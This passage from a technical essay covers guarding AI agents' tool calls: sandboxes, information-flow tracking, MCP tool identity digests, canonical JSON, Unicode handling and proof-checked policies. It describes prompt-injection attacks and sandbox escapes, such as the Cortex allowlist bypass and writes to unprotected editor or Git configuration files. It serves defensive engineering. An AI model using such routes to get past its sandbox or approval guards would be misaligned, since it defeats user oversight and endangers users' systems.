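| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

The lax sandbox allowed everything. The standard one, modelled on Claude Code's settings, protected important configuration files and limited network access to commonly used sites. The strict one made all files read-only and allowed connections only to sites that distribute software packages. All three successful attacks on the standard sandbox used the same method: writing to an editor's configuration file that the sandbox had not protected. A list of protected files inside a writable folder is also a denylist and can be incomplete in the same way.

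No fixed limit can be right for every task, because the same access may be harmless or harmful. Downloading a web page is usually fine, but the request leaks data if its address contains something confidential. Kim and colleagues therefore designed Flowsh, a shell that keeps track of where information has come from. Every file and website has a label that records whether its content is trusted and who may read it. The system works as follows:

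1. A command starts with the label of what the agent has already read.
2. Whenever the command or a program it started opens a file or connects to a site, Flowsh adds the restrictions of that source to the command's label.
3. Before a network request leaves the computer, Flowsh checks whether data with the current label may go to that destination.
4. Changes to files go into a separate layer. When the command ends, Flowsh checks them against the final label and applies them or asks the user.

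For instance, a command that has read both an untrusted web page and a confidential design document needs approval to send anything to an outside site, but a command that has read only one of them does not. Flowsh never interprets the command's text, and it identifies files by the numbers the file system assigns them, so it treats different paths to a file as the same file.

When Kim and colleagues allowed approvals, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office tasks with 1.2 requests per completed task. With the lax sandbox, a user who wanted the same assurance would have faced 6.7 requests per task. On the command-line tasks, the figures were 0.4 and 9.7. These tests used a perfect approver, and it is unknown whether people make better decisions with Flowsh's explanations. Flowsh's tracking also counts opening a file as reading all of it, so Flowsh blocks some requests that contain nothing confidential.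 It took 412 to 982 milliseconds per shell command, compared with 61 to 78 for the lax sandbox, and made whole tasks 17% to 34% slower.

A sandbox on the user's computer can't distinguish between effects on a remote server. If the calendar is hosted remotely, reading an event and deleting one both look like a connection to the same site. Flowsh gives each site a single label, so all of GitHub counts as one source. For remote services, the guard still has to check the tool and its arguments, which is why Anthropic's intermediate server examines the Git request itself.

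An agent can also cause effects outside the sandbox later, by writing a file inside the permitted folder with instructions that another program then runs without restrictions. Zed, a code editor, therefore doesn't let its agent request write access to the folder where Git keeps its settings, since Git can run scripts from there outside the sandbox. A sandbox may also cover less than its users expect. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, by Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, combines a sandbox with automated analysis of a tool's code. The analysis identifies effects such as network access so that the sandbox can apply policy checks to them.

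### The dispute over command allowlists

In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison commented on an attack against Cortex, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake. Cortex ran commands without approval if they were on a list of safe ones. Instructions hidden in a code repository led the agent to write a command that started with a listed name but also made the shell run something else. Snowflake's *CVE-2026-6442* attributes the flaw to improper validation of commands, which let later commands run outside the sandbox, and lists version 1.0.25 as fixed.

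The flaw arose because the guard and the shell parsed the command differently, which is a common risk when a guard matches on command text. But Willison (2026), in *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, considered such allowlists "inherently unreliable" in general, having seen them in many agent products. He would rather assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and limit the process with a sandbox outside the agent. In a longer article, Willison bases this on the view that anyone who can get text into a model's context controls which tools it uses next. An attacker with that control will choose a command that the allowlist permits.

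An allowlist does have an advantage over a denylist here. If A is the set of allowed actions, its author needs only

A ∩ F = ∅,

so that no allowed action has the unwanted effect. The author can check this by examining the entries in A, without having to think of every member of F. This works for commands whose every use is harmless. It fails as soon as the list contains a command that can start other programs, and a pattern that fixes only the beginning of a command leaves the author to judge every possible ending.

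A restriction may still reduce the danger without eliminating it. In the SecureGARD comparison with GPT-4o-mini, Tool Filter reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 27.3% to 9.0%. Progent, which applies privilege rules to tool calls, reduced it to 10.3% on AgentDojo and from 49.1% to 15.8% on another benchmark. These defences limit tools and their arguments, so the results are better evidence for restrictions in general than for shell command patterns. The attacks also came from fixed collections. Someone who had read the allowlist could prepare an attack that used only permitted actions, and the success rates might then be much higher.

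The reply is more convincing for accidents. A model that misunderstands its instructions isn't searching for an unlisted command, so it will usually write the ordinary one. The UT Austin slides recommend patterns for catching accidents but warn against relying on them for security. Cursor likewise describes its allowlist and its other settings for running commands as best-effort guardrails. A sandbox can't entirely replace these guardrails, because it allows the agent to delete the user's work inside the project folder. A prompt before common deletion commands would still prevent some of those mistakes.

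Willison's argument therefore applies to a command allowlist used as the only barrier, and much less to one used inside a sandbox. Some products instead let listed commands skip the sandbox. According to Cursor's documentation, commands on its allowlist run immediately, outside the sandbox. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a setting for commands that always run outside the sandbox, and another, switched on by default, that lets commands run outside it if the sandbox can't handle them. Such exceptions are practical because some programs need access that a sandbox denies. But protection for the listed commands again depends on a name, and a mistake in the list or in how the guard matches commands against it exposes the whole computer.

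## Rules for a stable and unambiguous action identity

A sandbox can't distinguish harmless from harmful requests to remote services, so the guard has to identify exactly which action it is allowing. The fixes in the earlier cases each covered part of that identification. WeKnora's fix covered which server a name belonged to, Cursor's covered what an approved name referred to, and PraisonAI's covered the arguments. For every call, a guard can combine all three in one record before making any decision.

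### One record for each call

Suppose the assistant lists Tuesday's events again, and `list_events` now also accepts a list of calendars and a maximum number of results. The guard parses the model's request and builds a record with four fields:

- the server's identifier, which the host assigned when the user connected the server;
- the tool's exact name as the server declared it, without any prefix;
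- a digest of the tool definition that the user approved;
- the arguments.

In canonical form, the record is a single line of JSON:

```
{"arguments":{"calendars":["home","work"],"end":"2026-12-08","limit":20,"start":"2026-12-08"},"definition":"D","server":"calendar","tool":"list_events"}
```

D stands for the 64 hexadecimal digits of a digest computed with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Write r for the record, C(r) for its canonical text and H for SHA-256. The action's identity is then

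id(r) = H(C(r)).

Two records with the same identity are the same record. If H(C(r)) = H(C(r′)), then C(r) = C(r′), because nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest. The canonical text is JSON, so parsing it gives back the original record, and r = r′. This holds only if C preserves every difference between records, which requires care with numbers.

The host has to choose the server's identifier because MCP servers report their own names. Zuplo, a gateway company, notes in its glossary of the July revision that the name a client reports is also unverified, so a gateway shouldn't use it for security decisions. The identifier must also determine where the call goes. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes how Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name but ignored the server's name when making the call. Cursor ran the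 first tool of that name in its list, whichever server the model had chosen. The list followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify that an approved tool is unchanged, and recommends storing digests of approved definitions. The proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool, but it was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). Published digests would help people compare versions, but a dishonest server can publish any digest, so the host should compute its own.

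Assay, a toolkit that records decisions about MCP calls, already does this with a digest of the tool's definition. *PLAN P56B TOOL DEFINITION DIGEST BINDING 2026q2* explains that the digest lets a reviewer see which definition a decision relied on, but doesn't make the tool safe or trusted. Assay computes the digest only from the definition in the server's tool list and never reconstructs it from a call. If the code doesn't support the definition's form, Assay produces no digest, and a guard should treat the tool as unknown.

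The digest has to cover the whole definition. In *hardened-mcp-server*, jkelly-dev1 found that a digest covering only what the approval dialog showed caught one of eight changes. This result comes from one developer's learning project, but the weakness applies widely, because an attacker can edit a field that the person never sees. Even a complete digest can miss a change in how programs interpret the definition. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz note that under the current revision of MCP, a schema with no stated version defaults to JSON Schema 2020-12. If a later revision changes that default, the same schema text could accept different arguments, so it's safer to state the version in the schema.

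The table shows how changes to the calendar call affect its identity.

| Change | Identity |
|---|---|
| Extra spaces or line breaks in the message | Same |
| Arguments in a different order | Same |
| `limit` written as 20.0 instead of 20 | Same |
| End date moved to Friday | Different |
| Calendars listed as "work", "home" | Different |
| One word changed in the tool's description | Different |
| New optional argument in the schema | Different |
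| Same tool on another server | Different |
| Accented letter in a calendar's name encoded another way | Different |

The order of the calendars probably makes no difference to the answer, but a general canonicalization function can't determine that. The worst result is an unnecessary prompt. A developer who knows the order is irrelevant can sort the list before the guard builds the record.

Merging records that differ is a worse mistake, because an approval for one action then covers another. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that computes a digest for each action and lets the executor run only the action with the approved digest. In its sample trace, two emails receive the same digest although the text of one has an extra space at the end. The space is harmless in an email but could matter in a password or a file name. A guard usually cannot safely merge different spellings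 of free text.

The record identifies an action but doesn't distinguish one occurrence from the next. When 64 workers sent a million copies of one request, Faramesh never ran it twice. This prevents accidental repetition, but a user may want to send the same reminder again next week. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for authorizing transactions, includes a single-use number and an expiry time in the digest, so two otherwise identical payments have different digests. The component that submits the payment also rebuilds the digest independently and compares it with the approved one. A standing permission to list events needs a digest without the single-use number, or it would never match a second call.

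### Canonical JSON

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form of JSON, which a program produces as follows:

1. It parses the text and rejects it if an object repeats a key, a string isn't valid Unicode, or a number doesn't fit the 64-bit floating-point format.
2. It sorts the keys of every object, including nested ones, and leaves lists in their original order.
3. It writes each string and number in the one way that the JavaScript standard prescribes. For example, 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30.
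4. It omits all spaces between elements and encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes.

The document is informational and not a formal internet standard, but other designs build on it. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the responses of model providers, uses it and therefore treats 1 and 1.0 as the same value. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, also sorts keys and keeps lists in their original order, but whether 1 and 1.0 count as equal depends on how the program represented the number beforehand. Two programs can both produce "sorted JSON" and still compute different digests unless they follow the same specification in every detail.

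RFC 8785 sorts JSON keys by their code units in UTF-16, the Unicode encoding JavaScript and Java use to store text. A program that sorts by bytes in UTF-8, another Unicode encoding, gets the same order for ordinary letters but a different one for some rare characters. Keys written in ASCII, which covers unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, avoid the problem.

The parser has to reject repeated keys because it may otherwise discard one of the copies before canonicalization begins. The sample code in RFC 8785, for example, starts from an object that a parser has already built. If the parser had dropped one of the two end dates in the calendar request, the guard would compute a valid digest using only the other, and the digest would not show that there had been two.

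Differences between large whole numbers can disappear in the same way. If parsing rounds two account numbers to the same value, their records have the same identity, and an approval for one account covers the other. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require applications to send numbers as text if they don't fit the number format. They expect the same for amounts of money, which programs normally don't store as floating-point numbers because of rounding.

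Some parsers immediately convert strings that contain a number or a date. In one of the specification's examples, this turns "055" into "55" and adds three decimal places to a time, so the digest changes although nobody has changed the value. The guard should compute the digest while these values are still plain strings, and convert them afterwards.

Canonical JSON also keeps the characters inside strings unchanged. If a letter has two encodings in Unicode, Rundgren and colleagues require every program to preserve the one it received.

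### ASCII for names and Unicode for content

Software handles tool names and server identifiers far more often than people do, so restricting them to ASCII causes little inconvenience. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), none of the standard normalization forms changes ASCII text. Two programs therefore can't normalize an ASCII name differently, even if they use different versions of Unicode. Model Context Protocol's *986 specify format for tool names* based its recommended character set on the patterns that clients such as VS Code already used, and excluded spaces and commas to avoid parsing problems. The official Python library only warns about names with other characters, so the host has to reject them itself.

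Some ASCII names still look alike. The lookalike data in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) maps the digit 1 to the lowercase letter l, and the two are hard to tell apart in many typefaces. Names that differ only in such characters, or only in capitalization, should trigger a warning when the user connects a server.

Arguments can't be limited to ASCII, because they contain people's names, event titles and messages in every language. But in Unicode, the letter Ç can be one character or a C followed by a separate cedilla. The two look identical, and the Unicode Consortium says programs should always treat them as equal. Normalization makes this easy by converting both to the same form. Form NFC uses the combined character where possible, and form NFD uses the separate ones. Form NFKC also merges characters that look different, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary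 9, or full-width and ordinary letters. According to the standard, programs should not apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because those differences can carry meaning.

The guard should leave most arguments unchanged and bind the approval to their exact characters. If an argument is a name that the guard looks up in a list, such as a calendar called "Curaçao", the guard can convert both the argument and the list to NFC before it builds the record. The executor must then receive the converted name. For files, the guard should instead compare the opened file, because a Linux disk can hold two files whose names differ only in how they encode one letter.

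NFKC works better for checking names than for converting them. The security standard advises against identifiers containing characters that NFKC would change. If a service rejects a username containing such characters, it doesn't have to decide whether that username belongs to someone else.

Since version 4.1, Unicode has guaranteed that a string's normalized form stays the same in later versions if the version used to normalize it included all the string's characters. A guard should therefore reject characters that aren't in the Unicode version it uses. Spotify's attackers used letters newer than those its conversion method covered. Joining two normalized strings can also produce one that isn't normalized, because an accent at the start of the second may combine with the last letter of the first. A client that adds a prefix to a Unicode name therefore has to normalize the result.

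Normalization doesn't help with different letters that look alike, such as those in the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of "scope". Such lookalikes are mainly a danger to the person who reads an approval prompt. Under the security standard's test, two names are confusable if they reduce to the same "skeleton". To compute a skeleton, a program arranges the characters in display order, separates accents from their letters, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its lookalikes, and separates the accents again.

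When a new server's display name has the same skeleton as a connected server's, the host can warn the user or refuse the new server. The skeleton shouldn't replace the name in the record, because it merges different names by design and may change with each version of Unicode. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* found that the lookalike table, which maps about 6,565 characters, and NFKC convert some characters differently, which is another reason to use the table only for detection.

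### Rules in order of what they prevent

The repairs suggest eight rules, of which the first ones prevent the most:

1. Run the call that the guard parsed and approved, never the original message. Otherwise, the server can receive a different tool name from the one an earlier program checked, as with Envoy's gateway.
2. Refuse any name, field or definition that the guard doesn't recognize. Cursor treated a protected file's name in different capitals as a new file and skipped the confirmation.
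3. Use the same server identifier and tool name to check a call and to route it. In WeKnora, a second server could take over a name that people and rules associated with the first.
4. Store each approval under the record's digest, or under limits that the user has seen. PraisonAI stored only the tool's name, so one approved command covered all later ones.
5. Ask again when the definition changes. Cursor continued to trust a configuration entry after somebody had changed its command.
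6. Resolve a path to an open file before comparing it with a rule. Claude Code compared the beginnings of paths and so allowed access to a neighbouring folder.
7. Keep tool names and server identifiers in ASCII and compare them exactly. Spotify's conversion of unusual letters let an attacker reset another user's password.
8. Log the call that ran beside the call that the guard approved. Otherwise, the log shows an approved call even when a different one ran.

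The rule to run the parsed call comes first because the other rules check only the guard's reading of the call, and those checks help little if the executor reads it differently. Refusing unknown input covers spellings that nobody has thought of, while the rules about servers, approvals, files and letters each deal with one kind of name. Logging is easy to add to an existing system and can reveal that another rule has failed, though it prevents nothing by itself.

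### Refusing unknown calls and recording known ones

A guard fails closed if it stops any call it can't identify. The tool may be missing from the registry, its definition may have changed, or the guard may have crashed. Fatmi interrupted Faramesh 200 times with timeouts and an emergency stop, and Faramesh denied or postponed the action each time.

Missing information inside a rule is harder to handle. Suppose a rule allows the agent to add an event if the calendar is not shared, but the server's reply leaves out whether it is. If the guard treats the missing value as "false", the rule's "not" turns it into "true" and the guard allows the call. The guard has to treat the missing value as an error that stops the call, even when the rule negates that value.

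The rules may also contain unknown names. A deny rule that matches no tool is either misspelled or out of date. It blocks nothing, so the host should report it at startup, as Claude Code does, and again after every change to the tool list.

For each decision, Faramesh logs the action's digest, the policy version, a digest of the system's state, the decision and the time. Each entry also contains the digest of the previous entry, so an edit to an old entry breaks the chain. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) reports that its software uses a similar log and a tool allowlist for each server in production. Someone who controls the whole log could still edit an entry and recompute every later one, so the operator should regularly copy the latest digest to another machine.

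To log what ran, the executor computes each call's identity from its own parsed values before running the call. A program then compares this identity with the approved one. Any mismatch is a parser differential found during ordinary use. If the executor makes the comparison before running the call, it can refuse a call that doesn't match.

### Tests that a builder can run

A round-trip test checks that the executor reads the same call that the guard approved. The builder takes an approved call u, writes it as text, has the executor parse the text, and confirms that the result is u. The test calls should include text in several scripts, empty lists, nested objects and the largest permitted numbers. RFC 8785 supplies sample data for sorting and for writing numbers, and Unicode publishes a conformance file for normalization.

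The builder should also run Spotify's idempotence test on the canonical form, because even established data can fail it. According to the Unicode Consortium, production problems meant that versions of its lookalike table before 7.0 were not idempotent in some cases.

To test whether renaming is injective, the builder generates the client's name for every pair of server and tool and counts the distinct names. If there are fewer names than pairs, at least two tools share a name.

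Tests should check that a call's digest stays the same when only spacing or key order changes, and that it changes when any argument, the definition or the server does. In one of Faramesh's tests, 10,000 runs of one action all produced the same digest. This test is useful, but a broken function that gave every action the same digest would also pass it.

Differential tests send the same message to the guard and to a test copy of the executor, then compare the tool and arguments that each extracts. A generator can produce ordinary messages from the tools' schemas and then vary their structure. Both programs may reject a message, but if both accept it, they must extract the same tool and arguments. The builder should repeat the tests after every library upgrade, because the fix for the MCP Go SDK's first flaw introduced its second. If somebody else owns the server, the builder may have no test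 copy and must then rely on writing simple, regular messages.

The rules can be wrong even when all of these tests pass. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to translate written company policies into rules for tool calls, then checked the rules against the tools' schemas. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. Some rules referred to arguments that their tools didn't have. Another required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which blocked the tools for identifying customers.

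Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules on recorded conversations from an agent without a guard. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in conversations where the agent had completed its task. Neither check requires a language model or a proof system, so a small team could apply both to rules it wrote by hand.

### Policies with machine-checked proofs

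Tests cover a sample of possible calls, while a proof can cover all of them. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote a guard in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A policy consists of permits, which place an action in an allowed class, requirements, which must also hold, and forbids, which block an action outright. The guard allows a call in context c exactly when

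(some permit holds in c) ∧ (every requirement holds in c) ∧ (no forbid holds in c) ∧ (the evaluation produced no error).

The context includes the call, facts from the environment and the history of earlier events, so a rule can require the agent to look up a booking before cancelling it. For calls that need consent, LeanGuard accepts each confirmation only once, and only for the exact action and state that the user saw.

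The team separately used temporal logic, which expresses statements about the order of events, to define what policies mean. They proved that the guard's decision agrees with that definition for every policy and history. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a new proof.

The team tested LeanGuard with five open Qwen models on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The policies had 45 rules for 43 tools and took 583 lines of Lean. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policies forbade; with it, they carried out none. The guard blocks such calls by design, so its effect on ordinary work is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without the guard and 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation. When the refusals included the violated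 rule and a hint, the agents completed 70.9%, and the difference from the unguarded rate could be due to chance. The hints also reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated fewer of them.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because this installation gave the agents no permission to change anything. The telephone-company results are a fairer measure of what such a guard can do, because harmless tasks there rarely require changes. Agents completed about 75% of those tasks with or without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

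LeanGuard's theorem takes the context c as given. A separate program, the adapter, produces c by parsing the call and collecting the facts about it. In the notation used for web filters, Lean proves that the guard applies the policy correctly to G(x), but not that G(x) = E(x). If the adapter and the tool parse a message differently, the theorem still holds, but for a call that never runs. Sankar and colleagues explicitly assume that the two interpretations match and that every consequential call passes through the guard.

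LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices. These faults only blocked calls and let none through, but they occurred in the unproved part of the system, with the kind of number that RFC 8785 advises sending as text. The best way to extend the proof's protection is to give the executor the same parsed call that the policy examined.

The proof also doesn't show that the Lean rules express what the company meant. A language model drafted them from the written policies, and people corrected them. The proof doesn't cover what the agent tells the user either. In all 289 attacks on DTap that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount.

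### What strictness costs

Pinning a definition means every update needs a new approval. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a post by a company that runs an MCP server, explains that operators update often because rewording a description changes how a model uses the tool, even when the schema stays the same. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but according to MCProspero, most clients ignore the announcement and keep using old definitions. A host that compares digests whenever it fetches the tool list doesn't depend on the announcement.

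If each update causes a prompt, users will probably start approving updates without reading them. In a company, an administrator can review a new definition once for everyone, and a personal host can show only the words that changed. Since the July revision of the protocol, tool lists no longer vary between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so one approved digest works for all of them. Accepting description changes without review would save more prompts, but it would also let a server give the model new instructions under an old approval. MCProspero cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had descriptions that significantly misrepresented the code. For those servers, a digest only ensures that the inaccurate description stays the same.

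Rejecting irregular messages breaks integrations that used to work. Jon Postel's advice to accept input liberally was meant to avoid this, and it helped incompatible early systems communicate. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023, RFC 9413) argues that the benefit is temporary. Once some programs tolerate an error, the developer who made it has no reason to fix it, and every new program has to tolerate it too. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some servers dropped connections if the opening message ended with an empty extension. These servers were so common that client developers had to learn about the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

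Thomson and Schinazi recommend a "virtuous intolerance", in which programs answer faulty messages with a clear error that reaches someone who can fix the fault. They consider this most important for a protocol's first implementations, because later ones copy whatever those accept. MCP is young enough for the advice to matter, although stricter handling could break many existing implementations. Thomson and Schinazi also consider tolerance especially harmful where security depends on programs interpreting a message the same way.

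Thomson and Schinazi limit this advice to cases where people can update their software, and warn that excluding too many participants can split a protocol into incompatible versions. The Internet Architecture Board approved the document broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that it applied in all situations. A strict rule can also fail if people don't follow it. BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, once required a network to reset its connection after any invalid update. Many operators found milder ways to handle invalid updates, and a later standard replaced the rule with precise instructions for each kind of error.

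A host can tighten its rules for tool calls in stages. It can reject repeated keys and duplicate tool names immediately, since no legitimate call depends on them. For names outside the recommended alphabet, it can first log which servers use them and tell the developers when it will start refusing those names. Until then, it can require a person to approve each call to those tools.
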